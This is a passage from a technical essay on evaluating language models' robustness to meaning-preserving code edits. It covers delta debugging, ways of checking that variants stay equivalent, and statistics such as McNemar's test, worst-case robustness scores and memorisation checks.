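| 4 | 3 4, with 5 6 7 8 | Wrong | The first half contributes 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 3, with 5 6 7 8 | Wrong | Edit 3 is needed |
| 6 | 5 6, with 1 2 3 4 | Wrong | The second half contributes 5 or 6 |
| 7 | 5, with 1 2 3 4 | Right | Edit 6 is needed |

From step 3 on, the search keeps all of one half in place while it narrows down the other. It finds the pair in seven tests, although eight edits have 256 possible combinations. An eighth test, with only edits 3 and 6, would confirm the result.

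The method assumes that adding edits to a failing variant never makes the model right again, that only one set of edits is responsible for the failure, and that every subset of the edits produces a program the tester can use. Language models can easily violate the first assumption. For example, an added edit might make the loop clearer and cancel the effect of the other two. The third assumption fails when one edit depends on another, such as an edit inside a loop that an earlier edit created. The tester must also check that each subset preserves the program's meaning.

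A later version of the algorithm, *ddmin*, needs fewer assumptions. It guarantees a *1-minimal* result, in which removing any single edit makes the failure disappear. Removing two at once might still leave a smaller failing set. Cleve and Zeller report that it needs at most n² + 3n tests for n changes, which is 88 for eight edits. Grouping related changes can greatly reduce the number of tests. In one search through 8,721 changes to a debugger, grouping them by function cut it from 470 to 97.

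Researchers have also used delta debugging to shrink the program itself. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) and *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) both describe removing pieces of code for as long as a model's prediction stays the same. The remaining code suggests what the prediction depends on, but it is often no longer a working program. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) reports that removing whole branches of the syntax tree eliminated about 20% more tokens than removing sequences of tokens.

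### When the model's answers vary

Delta debugging expects each test to give the same result every time, which a language model can't guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong 60% of the time when edits 3 and 6 are both present, and 10% of the time otherwise. If the tester asks once per step, the chance that all seven answers match the table is

0.9⁴ × 0.6³ ≈ 14%.

One misleading answer can send the search into the wrong half, and it will still end by naming some edit as the cause.

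Repeating each question makes this much less likely. If the tester asks 20 times per step and counts the variant as failing when at least 7 answers are wrong, the tester gets all seven steps right about 97% of the time. That takes 140 questions instead of seven. The tester should then retest the seed, each remaining edit alone and the final combination, because the answers that guided the search may have favoured that combination by chance.

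Repetition can't help if the error rate rises gradually as edits are added. Edit 3 might raise it from 10% to 30% by itself, and edit 6 might raise it further. Whether edit 3 alone causes the failure then depends on where the tester sets the threshold, so the error rate for each combination of edits is more informative than a minimal set of edits.

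## Checking that a variant still means the same

A wrong answer on a variant counts against the model only if the variant still does what its seed program did. Published transformations often fail to guarantee this. Hort and colleagues tried 39 and rejected 23 for this reason, including all those from a tool called NatGen. They had collected 94 transformations from 28 publications, and the 39 came from four publications that shared code for several C or C++ transformations. They applied each one to functions from Devign, a collection of C and C++ functions labeled "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", and read up to 20 of the results by hand, sometimes stopping early if they found an error.

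One altered function was enough to reject a transformation, so a transformation that fails once in 20 counts the same as one that always fails. Rejecting 23 of 39 transformations therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the variants were wrong. Some of the errors also involve code that the original authors may never have seen, because they worked with other datasets.

The 16 transformations that passed may contain errors too. Suppose a transformation goes wrong in 5% of functions. The chance that 20 randomly chosen functions all come out right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. More generally, if 20 checks find no errors, the error rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

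(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes 299 clean checks. The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the person reading the code never overlooks an error.

Hort and colleagues then applied the 16 transformations to Devign's test functions and gave the results to two small models trained to detect vulnerabilities, VulBERTa and PLBART. The predicted label changed in 49% of cases, about as often as it would with random guessing. Faulty edits probably don't explain most of these changes, because nearly two-thirds of the variants came from four transformations that applied to every function and changed only spacing, comments or dead code. Hort and colleagues had hoped that a majority vote over a function and its variants would improve accuracy, but it lowered VulBERTa's accuracy from 65% to 51%, which is worse than answering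 "not vulnerable" every time.

Tools that programmers use every day make similar errors. Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, examined 217 apparently successful rewrites of a Python project by Rope, a library for reorganising code. An experienced developer judged that 64 of them changed behaviour. In one case, the class `WordList` had its own `extend` method, which converted each new string into a `Word`. Rope deleted the method. The program still ran without an error, but calls to `extend` now used the ordinary list method, which left the strings unconverted.

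Of the 64 cases, 52 came from inlining methods, which replaces calls to a method with the method's body. Only four came from renaming methods and fields. The developer worked alone and saw only the changed lines, but Rope's maintainers accepted 12 of the 13 distinct bugs that Oliveira and colleagues reported.

### An error that a test can miss

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska illustrate their transformations with a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. With different names, it looks like this:

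```python
def sum_evens(items):
    total = 0
    for x in items:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
        else:
            total += 0
    return total
```

Their unrolled version handles the last item in separate code after the loop. With the same new names, that code is:

```python
    if len(items) > i:
        x = items[i]
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
        else:
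            total += x
```

The last line adds `x` where the original adds 0. This may be a misprint, and it isn't evidence of a fault in the tested variants. But a single test could miss the error in a program with this line. Given `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the program correctly returns 6, because the last number is even. Given `[1]`, it returns 1 instead of 0, and it is wrong for every list of whole numbers that ends in an odd number.

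Orvalho and Kwiatkowska define a semantics-preserving mutation as one that gives the expected outputs on a test suite. If the suite contained only `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, this variant would meet the definition.

The table shows how various checks would handle this error and an earlier one, replacing `x > 2` with `not x <= 2`, which gives a different result when `x` is NaN.

| Check | Faulty unrolling | Faulty comparison |
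|---|---|---|
| Compile the variant | Misses it | Misses it |
| Run one test with a typical list | Misses it if the last number is even | Misses it |
| See which edited lines the test runs | Shows that the faulty line never ran | Shows nothing wrong |
| Compare both programs on random lists of integers | Finds it quickly | Misses it |
| Do the same with lists that include NaN | Finds it | Finds it |
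| Ask a solver, treating numbers as integers | Finds it | Reports that the programs are equivalent |
| Ask a solver, treating numbers as floating-point values | Finds it | Finds it |

### Why no checker can settle every case

A perfect checker would be able to solve the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. To find out, someone could write these two functions:

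```python
def a():
    run(program, data)
    return 0

def b():
    return 0
```

Suppose `run` executes the program in isolation, so that nothing it prints or raises gets out. If the program finishes, `a` and `b` behave identically. If it runs forever, only `b` returns. A checker that could compare any two functions could therefore determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Hooda and colleagues make the same point by citing Rice's theorem, a broader result about program behaviour.

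This rules out a method that works for every pair of programs, but many individual pairs are easy to prove equivalent. Testers also know exactly which lines differ and which rule changed them, which makes their task easier than comparing two unrelated programs.

### Compiling and running the existing tests

Compiling a variant takes little time and catches violations of the language's rules, such as using a C variable outside the block that declares it. It catches less in Python, where an undefined name in a function raises an error only when that line runs. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) points out that even Rust's compiler, which enforces strict rules about how programs share memory, can accept a rewritten program that behaves differently from the original.

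Running the seed's existing tests catches much more, but benchmark tests have large gaps. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python solutions from three benchmarks. They ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of the 3,538 rewrites that ran properly, 933 gave a different output at least once, and 202 of those had passed every benchmark test.

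Having more tests didn't help much. The benchmark MBPP has three tests per problem and missed 21.6% of the altered programs, while APPS has 21 per problem and missed 22.4%. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests may follow the same paths through the code.

These figures also roughly indicate how many errors remain after testing. If all the equivalent rewrites passed the tests, about 7% of the programs that passed were wrong. Rules with careful applicability conditions should produce fewer errors than free rewriting by a model, so the share for typical variants is probably lower.

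Tests for whole repositories have gaps as well. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 produced patches that passed the tests for 85.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Language models then wrote extra tests to find cases where a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. Only 58.2% of the tasks had a patch that passed these tests too, so nearly a third of the patches that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

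Some of those patches may still be acceptable, since a bug report can allow more than one behaviour. Earlier audits found fewer errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one in which an average of 7.8% of test-passing patches from three systems were incorrect.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a typical gap in test coverage, found in a task from the web framework Django. The developers' tests check the output of `escape()` but never run `urlize()`, which processes links and depends on the same change. A patch that fixes only `escape()` passes every test, and the tests would also miss an edit that broke `urlize()`.

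### Checking that the tests reach the edit

*SWE-ABS* (2026) identifies two reasons tests can accept wrong code. In a *coverage gap*, no test runs the changed code. In a *semantic blind spot*, a test runs it but doesn't check the result closely enough.

A tool that records which lines run during the tests makes coverage gaps easy to find. For the faulty unrolling, it would show that the last line never runs on `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. The tester can then add a list that ends in an odd number, or leave out edits at sites that no test reaches. The tool should also record whether each condition has been both true and false.

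The tester can check whether the tests would catch a faulty rewrite by making a contrast edit at the same site. If the semantics-preserving edit rewrites `x > 2`, for example, the tester temporarily changes the condition to `x > 3` and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they would probably have missed a faulty rewrite too. Ma and colleagues use a similar check on formal descriptions of what a program should do. They change one operator at a time in a correct program and require that most of the changed versions no longer fit the description.

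Neither check would expose the NaN error. A test on `[1, 3, 5]` runs every line of the function from the first section, makes the condition both true and false, and fails if the condition is changed to `x > 3`. A suite can therefore score well on both checks without testing unusual values such as NaN.

### Comparing both programs on generated inputs

*Differential testing* runs the seed and the variant on the same inputs and compares their behavior. The tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs, so thousands of inputs can be generated automatically. The main difficulty is producing valid inputs. For example, binary search requires a sorted list, and random lists are rarely sorted.

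Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, use a language model to write the input generator. For a binary search, it produces sorted lists of distinct integers and picks a target that is sometimes in the list and sometimes not. The tool then works in three stages:

1. It runs the generator on 100 random byte sequences and checks that the original program accepts every resulting input. If not, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in total.
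2. It runs both programs on generated inputs and changes the underlying bytes to reach parts of either program that haven't run yet.
3. It stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds, and reports the share of inputs on which the programs agreed, along with any counterexamples.

On average, the inputs covered 96% of the branches in the original Python programs and 99% in the Java ones.

Comparing the two programs' outputs with `==` can give wrong results. Python treats `1` and `True` as equal, so `==` would miss an edit that makes a function return `True` instead of `1`. NaN isn't equal to itself, so `==` would report a difference when both programs return NaN. Each program also needs its own copy of the input. Otherwise, if the seed sorts a list in place, the variant receives the sorted list.

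Error handling is easy to neglect. DIFUZZI builds its generators to avoid inputs on which the original fails. If the original and the variant both fail on an input anyway, it counts them as agreeing, so an edit that changes one exception into another would pass. It also compares only returned values and printed text, so it would miss a change to a file or a global variable.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, checked 51 transformations. Each transformation has its own conditions for when it can be applied, and their tool parses the code again after every edit. For complete programs, they also compiled the variants and compared exit status, printed output and written files with the original's. They found no differences in 1,165 programs. This is good evidence that obvious errors were rare, but they averaged only about 4.5 usable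 inputs per program and kept only inputs on which the original finished normally. A third collection contained Java methods without their surrounding classes, so they could only check that those variants parsed.

### Asking a language model

Another option is to show a language model both programs and ask whether they are equivalent. Dristi and Dwyer compared DIFUZZI with three models, using the benchmarks' tests to judge which pairs were equivalent. When the programs differed by one small planted error, the models detected 95% to 100% of the non-equivalent pairs. When the programs were written separately, Kimi K2.5 detected 82%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 75% and Qwen 2.5 Coder 51%, while DIFUZZI detected 92%.

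Models can also raise many false alarms. Oliveira and colleagues gave the Rope rewrites to gpt-oss-20b, which found 91% of those that the developer considered changed in meaning, but a third of its warnings were wrong by the developer's standard. GPT-5.2 Thinking found all 64 of these rewrites but also flagged 133 others. Many of those warnings concerned code outside the changed lines, such as a subclass that might replace a newly added method. Some warnings would be justified under the strict definition of equivalence.

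A tester can reduce false alarms by asking the model for an input that shows the difference, then running both programs on it. If the outputs differ, the programs are not equivalent. For the planted errors, 93% of Kimi's suggested inputs produced different outputs, compared with 43% of Qwen's.

Using a model only as a filter can make the test too easy. If the model wrongly rejects equivalent variants that look confusing, the tester throws out the ones that other models are most likely to get wrong.

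### Asking a solver

Random inputs can easily miss an error that depends on one particular value. If a variant behaves differently from its seed only when `x` is 918,273,645, a random 32-bit integer has about a one in four billion chance of revealing the difference.

*Symbolic execution* avoids this by running a program with unknowns in place of input values and recording the conditions that lead to each path. A *solver*, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, then looks for an input on which the seed and variant end differently. Dristi and Dwyer name CrossHair as a tool that compares Python programs this way.

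For the faulty comparison, the solver has to find an `x` for which

(x > 2) ≠ ¬(x ≤ 2).

It proves that no such value exists if it treats `x` as an integer, but finds NaN if it treats `x` as a floating-point number. Both answers are correct for their types, so a tester who chooses the wrong type can get a valid proof that doesn't apply to the code being tested.

Loops are harder to check because each extra iteration creates new paths. Tools often check only inputs up to a certain size, such as lists of up to five items. A limit of one item is enough to find the faulty unrolling, since it behaves differently from the original on the list `[1]`. But if the solver finds no difference within the limit, the two versions could still behave differently on longer lists. Calls to libraries and other files are also hard to check because the solver needs a description of what they do.

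### Proving that the edit is safe

A mathematical proof can cover inputs of any size. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) kept a variant only if they had a proof that it gives the same result as the original on every input. The originals were short programs in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. An automatic search through a fixed list of proof methods found proofs for 458 of 532 candidates.

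The search certified all 32 variants with swapped `if` and `else` branches, but only 50 of 122 with swapped operands. Nearly all the operand swaps it failed to certify were in recursive functions. Proofs about such functions often need induction, and the search couldn't construct inductive proofs. Mandiga and Li stress that a failed search doesn't show that a variant is wrong. But discarding these variants skews the test toward simple code, as cautious applicability conditions do.

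Proving once that a transformation preserves meaning can be more efficient than proving it separately for every variant. *HELIX* (2026) does this for a small mathematical language used in control systems, with a proof for each rewriting rule. When the system rewrites an expression, it records the rules it applied and combines their proofs into one for the whole rewrite. The proof checker Coq rejects the result if any step is unsound.

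Doing the same for Python would require a formal description of every language feature that a rule might affect. The tester would also have to prove that each site meets the rule's applicability condition, which can be hard when a program looks up its own names or receives values of unknown types.

A proof also covers only the formal version of a program, which may differ from the code that runs. Ma and colleagues wrote formal versions of the fixes for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and stated their assumptions about the existing functions each fix calls. To check that these versions matched the real code, they compared executable copies with the repository code on at least 100,000 generated inputs per task. Two of their three verification systems use languages they couldn't run directly, so an AI agent translated the formal version into Python. They consider this translation the weakest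 part of their guarantee.

### When an error changes the score

The effect of an undetected error depends on where the right answer comes from. In output prediction, the tester can get it by running the variant on the chosen input. For the faulty unrolling and the input `[1]`, the recorded answer would be 1, and a model that answers 1 would correctly get credit. But the seed and variant no longer perform the same calculation, so the tester should leave out any pair with different outputs when measuring degradation.

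An edit that changes what the code does can also invalidate defect labels and repair tasks. If it adds a memory error to a function labelled "not vulnerable", a model that reports the error is marked wrong. In a repair task, an edit might break a feature that the tests check, so that even a correct fix for the reported bug fails. It might also remove the bug, and then a model can pass without changing anything.

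Two test runs catch many such problems in repair tasks. The tests for the bug should still fail on the unrepaired variant. All the required tests should pass after the tester applies a known correct patch, adjusted to fit the edited code.

A simple formula shows how much faulty variants can distort a result. Let *e* be the share of variants whose behaviour has changed, *a* the model's true score, and *w* the chance that its answer on a changed variant matches the outdated answer key. Then

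measured score = (1 − e)a + ew.

Suppose a model's true score is 95%, 5% of the variants are faulty, and the model matches the outdated answer on 10% of those. The measured score is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075.

The model's accuracy appears to have dropped by 4.25 percentage points, although the edits didn't reduce it. This apparent drop is large compared with many real effects. The biggest average drop Mahmud and colleagues measured for coding agents was 6.7 points.

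The false drop equals e(a − w), so it tends to be larger for better models. With the same *e* and *w*, a model with a true score of 50% would appear to lose only 2 points. A tester could wrongly conclude that the stronger model is less robust. A model that has memorized the seed's answer has an even bigger advantage, because it will often match the outdated key on a faulty variant, while a model that analyzes the code carefully won't.

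If 20 random checks find no errors, the error rate *e* could still be as high as 14%, which in this example would cause a false drop of almost 12 points. To keep the false drop below one point, *e* must be below about 1.2%, and confirming that takes about 250 random checks with no errors.

Checking only the variants on which the model failed is more efficient. In the example, the model fails on 9.25% of all variants, and nearly half of those failures (4.5 points) come from the 5% of variants that are faulty. Fuzzing or reading only the failures would therefore find most of the faulty variants. It would miss those on which the model happened to match the old answer, but they have little effect on the score here.

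### Small risks over many edits

The earlier example of a repository with 2,000 edited sites assumed one error per 1,000 sites. Even a rule that fails at one site in 10,000 has a 9.5% chance of causing at least one error among 1,000 edited sites, if errors are independent. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rule that fails at no more than about one site in 100,000. Showing that a rule is this reliable would take about 300,000 randomly chosen sites with no errors, far more than anyone could check by hand. Not every error affects the code that a task depends on, so the share of variants with a wrong score may be lower than the share with an error.

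Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a rule that mishandles a coding pattern will probably fail wherever a project uses that pattern. One project might contain dozens of errors and another none, so a clean result on one is weak evidence about the next. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* describes a validation step that tries each generated transformation on several programs and discards it if it changes the behaviour of any of them. This step can remove a bad rule only if one of the programs contains the pattern that the rule mishandles.

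Checking the finished variants can catch errors that arise when edits interact. Mahmud and colleagues tested each transformation only on its own, but Xu and colleagues ran their comparisons on variants that combined all 51, so they could detect these errors too. In a repository, running the existing tests once on each variant before giving it to an agent would catch some of them, and would usually cost much less than the agent's attempt to fix the bug.

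## Measuring the effect of an edit

Even with sound variants, a tester has to separate the effect of an edit from ordinary variation in the model's answers. The simplest measure is *degradation*, the success rate on the seed programs minus the success rate on their variants. As an average, it can hide a lot of movement in individual results. In this invented example, a model attempts 800 seed programs and one variant of each:

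| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed right | 540 | 60 |
| Seed wrong | 20 | 180 |

The model solved 600 seeds and 560 variants, so its accuracy fell from 75% to 70%, a degradation of 5 percentage points. But its result changed on 80 programs, because it lost 60 and gained 20. With L losses and G gains among N programs,

degradation = (L − G)/N = 5%

flip rate = (L + G)/N = 10%.

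*Consistency* is the share of programs with the same result on both versions, here 90%. If 40 programs had changed from pass to fail and 40 from fail to pass, the flip rate would still be 10%, but degradation would be zero.

Studies define flips differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which tests models on reworded maths problems, counts only correct answers that become wrong, which would give a flip rate of 7.5% here. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts every changed answer, even when one wrong answer replaces another. Under one kind of perturbation, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano.

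Some flips would happen without any edit. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each program on each attempt, two runs on identical code will give different results for 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of programs. A tester can measure this baseline by running the model on the seeds twice and counting the flips.

### McNemar's test

If an edit has no effect, chance flips should be losses about as often as gains. *McNemar's test* treats each flip as a coin toss and checks whether the split is too uneven to be luck. Among 80 flips, the expected number of losses is 40, with a standard deviation of √80/2, or about 4.5. The 60 losses in the example are about 4.5 standard deviations above that. McNemar's statistic is the square of this distance:

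(L − G)²/(L + G) = (60 − 20)²/80 = 20.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 20 or higher less than 0.001% of the time. The calculation does not use the 720 programs whose results were unchanged.

This formula is an approximation and becomes unreliable when there are few flips, but a tester can calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method solves eight that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved. In nine fair tosses, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is 20/512, or 3.9%. Five flips cannot meet the usual 5% threshold, because even five losses and no gains give a probability of 6.3%.

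The exact test is somewhat too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 2.1% for the split of 8 to 1. The choice of test rarely matters unless the result is near the threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes two models whose scores differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a probability of 4.9% and the exact test gave 5.4%.

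Kotawala also gives a formula for how many items a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a degradation Δ at the 5% level, with a flip rate F, it becomes

N ≈ 7.85 × (F − Δ²)/Δ².

With a flip rate of 10%, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 306 programs, and detecting a 1-point drop takes about 7,800. These numbers would be larger without pairing. In Kotawala's analysis of 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, treating the two models' scores as separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as comparing the models question by question.

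McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If a tester makes five variants of each of 160 seeds, the 800 pairs contain less information than 800 different programs would, because a model that fails on one variant will often fail on others from the same seed. The tester can instead use a *bootstrap*, which involves drawing 160 seeds at random with replacement, keeping each seed's variants together, recalculating the degradation, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the true degradation. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which tests whether models change their answers when the order of multiple-choice options changes, similarly resamples whole questions 10,000 times.

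Testing many transformations also makes false alarms more likely. If 14 transformations have no effect and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, if the tests are independent. *A, B, C, or Stable?* makes 36 comparisons per benchmark and uses *Holm's correction*, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

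### ReCode's worst-case measures

An average over variants doesn't show how often a model handles every variant of a program. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, introduced three measures for this. They make s random variants of each prompt with each transformation, and count the model as robust on a prompt only if its code passes the tests for all s of them. With one answer per variant, the measures are:

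- *Robust pass*, RP = (problems with all s variants right)/N.
- *Robust drop*, RD = (P − RP)/P, where P is the success rate on the original prompts.
- *Robust relative*, RR = (RC⁻ + RC⁺)/N. RC⁻ counts problems where the original is right and at least one variant is wrong. RC⁺ counts problems where the original is wrong and at least one variant is right.

For example, a model might solve 60 of 100 original problems. For 42 of those 60, it also solves all five variants, and for the other 18 it fails at least one. For six of the 40 problems it failed, it solves at least one variant, and for one of those six it solves all five. Robust pass is then (42 + 1)/100 = 43%, robust drop is (60 − 43)/60 = 28%, and robust relative is (18 + 6)/100 = 24%.

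When a model gives n answers to each variant, Wang and colleagues group them into n rounds, with one answer to each variant per round. If r of the rounds are entirely correct, the problem's robust pass for k tries is

1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds from n. This is the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen rounds is entirely correct. The overall score is the average over all problems.

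Papers define "robust drop" differently. ReCode defines it as a relative loss, so a fall from 10% to 5% counts as 50%, while a fall from 90% to 85% counts as about 6%. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* defines it as accuracy on changed inputs minus accuracy on the originals, in percentage points, so a negative number means a loss.

### How chance lowers worst-case scores

Worst-case scores can make a model look fragile when the edits have no effect on it. If a model solves every program 90% of the time, whatever the edit, the chance that it solves five variants in a row is

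0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Its robust drop would be 34%. Its robust relative would be about 47%, because the original and at least one variant often give different results by chance.

The remedy is to run the seed program as many times as there are variants. This model would also solve the seed five times in a row 59% of the time, so the difference between the two scores would correctly be zero. The same precaution applies when a tester keeps only the seeds that a model solved once. This model would score 100% on those seeds because of the selection, and 90% on their variants. Running the selected seeds again would show that its true success rate on them is also 90%.

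Worst-case scores also depend on the number of variants. Wang and colleagues use five per transformation and found that drops grow as the number increases. *CodeFort* (2024) uses ten, and the model with a 90% success rate would solve all ten only 35% of the time. ReCode's scores for whole categories are even stricter because they require success on every variant of every transformation in the category, up to 50 variants for changes to the written description and up to 30 for changes to syntax. If each variant had an independent 1% chance of failure, a model would pass all 50 description variants 61% of the time and all 30 syntax variants 74% of the time. Comparisons between the categories therefore partly reflect the number of variants.

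Wang and colleagues reduce randomness with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. Repeated runs on the seed then normally give the same answer, so they can't provide a baseline. But when the model is close to choosing a different answer, almost any change to the text might change its answer. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that different kinds of meaning-preserving changes had largely equivalent effects on several benchmarks, as if they were arbitrary noise. A tester using greedy decoding can instead use a trivial edit, such as an extra blank line, as the baseline for more substantial edits.

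Errors are rarely independent, because some programs are harder for models than others. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* gives models ten new inputs for each function and reports how often they predict every output correctly. GPT-5 Nano was right on 96.6% of the new inputs and got all ten right for 82.8% of functions. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 71%, so its errors were concentrated in fewer functions.

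### Two sources of randomness

A model's result on a random variant depends on which variant the tester draws and on random variation in the model's output between runs. Mahmud and colleagues separate these two sources of variation to decide how best to use a limited number of runs.

Let p be the probability that a model succeeds on a particular variant of a program. Across variants, p has mean μ and variance σ². A single run on one variant either succeeds or fails, so its outcome has variance p(1 − p). Let ν be the average of this run-to-run variance over all variants. To estimate μ, the tester draws N variants and runs the model K times on each, for a total of R = NK runs.

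1. The success rate on one randomly drawn variant has variance σ² + ν/K. More runs reduce the second term but not the first, because the tester still has only one variant.
2. The average over N independent variants has variance σ²/N + ν/(NK).
3. Since N = R/K, this equals (Kσ² + ν)/R.

For a fixed R, the variance is smallest when K = 1, unless σ² is zero, in which case K makes no difference. The estimate is unbiased for any K, because even a single run gives an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of p.

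The options compare as follows when R = 20, σ² = 0.02 and ν = 0.10. The standard error is the square root of the variance and measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true average.

| Runs per variant (K) | Number of variants | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | (0.02 + 0.10)/20 = 0.006 | 7.7 points |
| 5 | 4 | (0.10 + 0.10)/20 = 0.010 | 10.0 points |

With five runs per variant, a tester would need about 33 runs to match the precision of 20 runs on 20 different variants.

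One run per variant is a poor way to judge a single variant, though, because a failure could mean that the model almost always fails on that variant or that it was unlucky on an easy one. Single runs also can't show whether variants differ in difficulty. One model might have an 80% chance of solving each variant, while another always solves 80% of the variants and never solves the rest. Both score about 80% with one run per variant. If the tester runs every variant twice, the second model gets the same result both times on every variant, while the first does so on only about 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²).

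The formula also assumes that making a variant costs nothing. If preparing and checking one costs as much as m model runs, the most efficient number of runs per variant is roughly √(mν/σ²). With the values above and m = 5, this gives five runs. With coding agents, a run usually costs far more than an automatic edit, so one run per variant is normally better.

The seed's success rate is also uncertain, though only the model's randomness affects it. Mahmud and colleagues run an agent 20 times on each unedited repository and once on each of 20 variants. With this many runs, the success rate on a single task has to change by roughly 25 points before the 95% interval excludes zero. Even when an agent succeeds in all 40 runs, the interval extends 16 points on either side of zero. Averaging over many tasks gives a much narrower interval, but their interval covers only random variation on the tasks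 they chose. A claim about software in general would also have to allow for differences between tasks, which more runs on the same tasks can't reduce.

### Making the comparison fair

A transformation that changes loops has no effect on a program without them. If it lowers accuracy by 8 points on the 100 programs with loops, but the tester averages over all 800 programs, the measured drop is only 1 point. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by discarding any variant identical to its original and averaging each method's results only over the inputs it changed.

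The baseline for an edit must be the model's score on the seed programs that were edited. For example, a model might solve 80% of all seeds but only 65% of those with loops. If it solves 64% of the variants with rewritten loops, the edit lowered its score by 1 percentage point. Comparing 64% with 80% would overstate the drop as 16 points.

Ackerman and colleagues also give each original input equal weight, by calculating the share of its variants for which the outcome changed and averaging these shares over the inputs. In their test of a system that translates COBOL into Java, an edit changed the result of at least one of a dozen checks about 29% of the time. This figure rises with the number of checks, and it includes improvements. For example, one edit to line breaks often led to Java that a parser could read when the original translation was unreadable. Translating identical COBOL twice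 and measuring how often the checks change would show how much of the 29% is due to chance.

The model must get the same number of attempts at the seed and the variant. A model with a 60% chance of success per attempt has a 94% chance of at least one success in three attempts. The tester should also treat missing answers and timeouts the same way for both. *A, B, C, or Stable?* counts questions without a usable answer as wrong.

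The prompt, model version, sampling settings and available tools should be the same for seeds and variants. Mahmud and colleagues use identical settings for both and start every run in a fresh environment. When a company hosts the model, running the seeds in January and the variants in March could mistake the effect of a model update for the effect of the edits. Alternating between seeds and variants avoids this. Even a fixed limit on answer length can affect the two versions differently. In CodeCrash, false hints more than doubled the length of some models' reasoning, so a tight limit could cut off answers that would have been correct.

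Inert code also makes a program longer, which may lower accuracy regardless of what the code contains. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats prompt padding as a separate perturbation and reports that performance worsens as more padding is added. To control for length, the tester can make a second variant that replaces the inert code with a neutral comment of the same number of tokens. If a model scores 90% on the seeds, 86% with the comment and 80% with the inert code, about 4 points of the drop come from added length and 6 from the code itself. The comment is an imperfect control because models may ignore comments more easily than code, so some of those 6 points may be an effect of adding any code, whatever it contains.

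### Testing for memorised answers

Many benchmark problems are public, so models may have seen them and their solutions in training. Testing a model on a variant can help check for this, because the variant's exact text is unlikely to appear in the training data. The edit may disrupt recall if the model solved the seed from memory, but should matter less if it works out the answer from the code. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* uses similar reasoning for questions in ordinary language. It reports few cases where a model did unusually well on the original wording but not on paraphrases, and takes this as a sign of little contamination.

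A drop alone doesn't prove memorisation. The edit may make any program harder to follow, including one the model has never seen. Unusual names or added length can do the same, and a variant with altered meaning can create a false drop. A better test applies the same edits to similar programs written after the model's training ended. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Programs | Accuracy on seeds | Accuracy on variants | Degradation |
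|---|---|---|---|
| Published before training | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Written after training | 84% | 80% | 4 points |

The 4-point drop on new programs can't come from memorising them, so it estimates how much difficulty the edits add. The remaining 8 points of the drop on old programs are evidence of memorisation, provided the two sets are similar enough for the edits to be equally hard in both. Random variation affects all four scores, so the tester needs a confidence interval for the 8-point difference.

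Stable performance doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a model that still recognises the program can give the original answer, which remains correct. New inputs can expose this, as can contrast edits.

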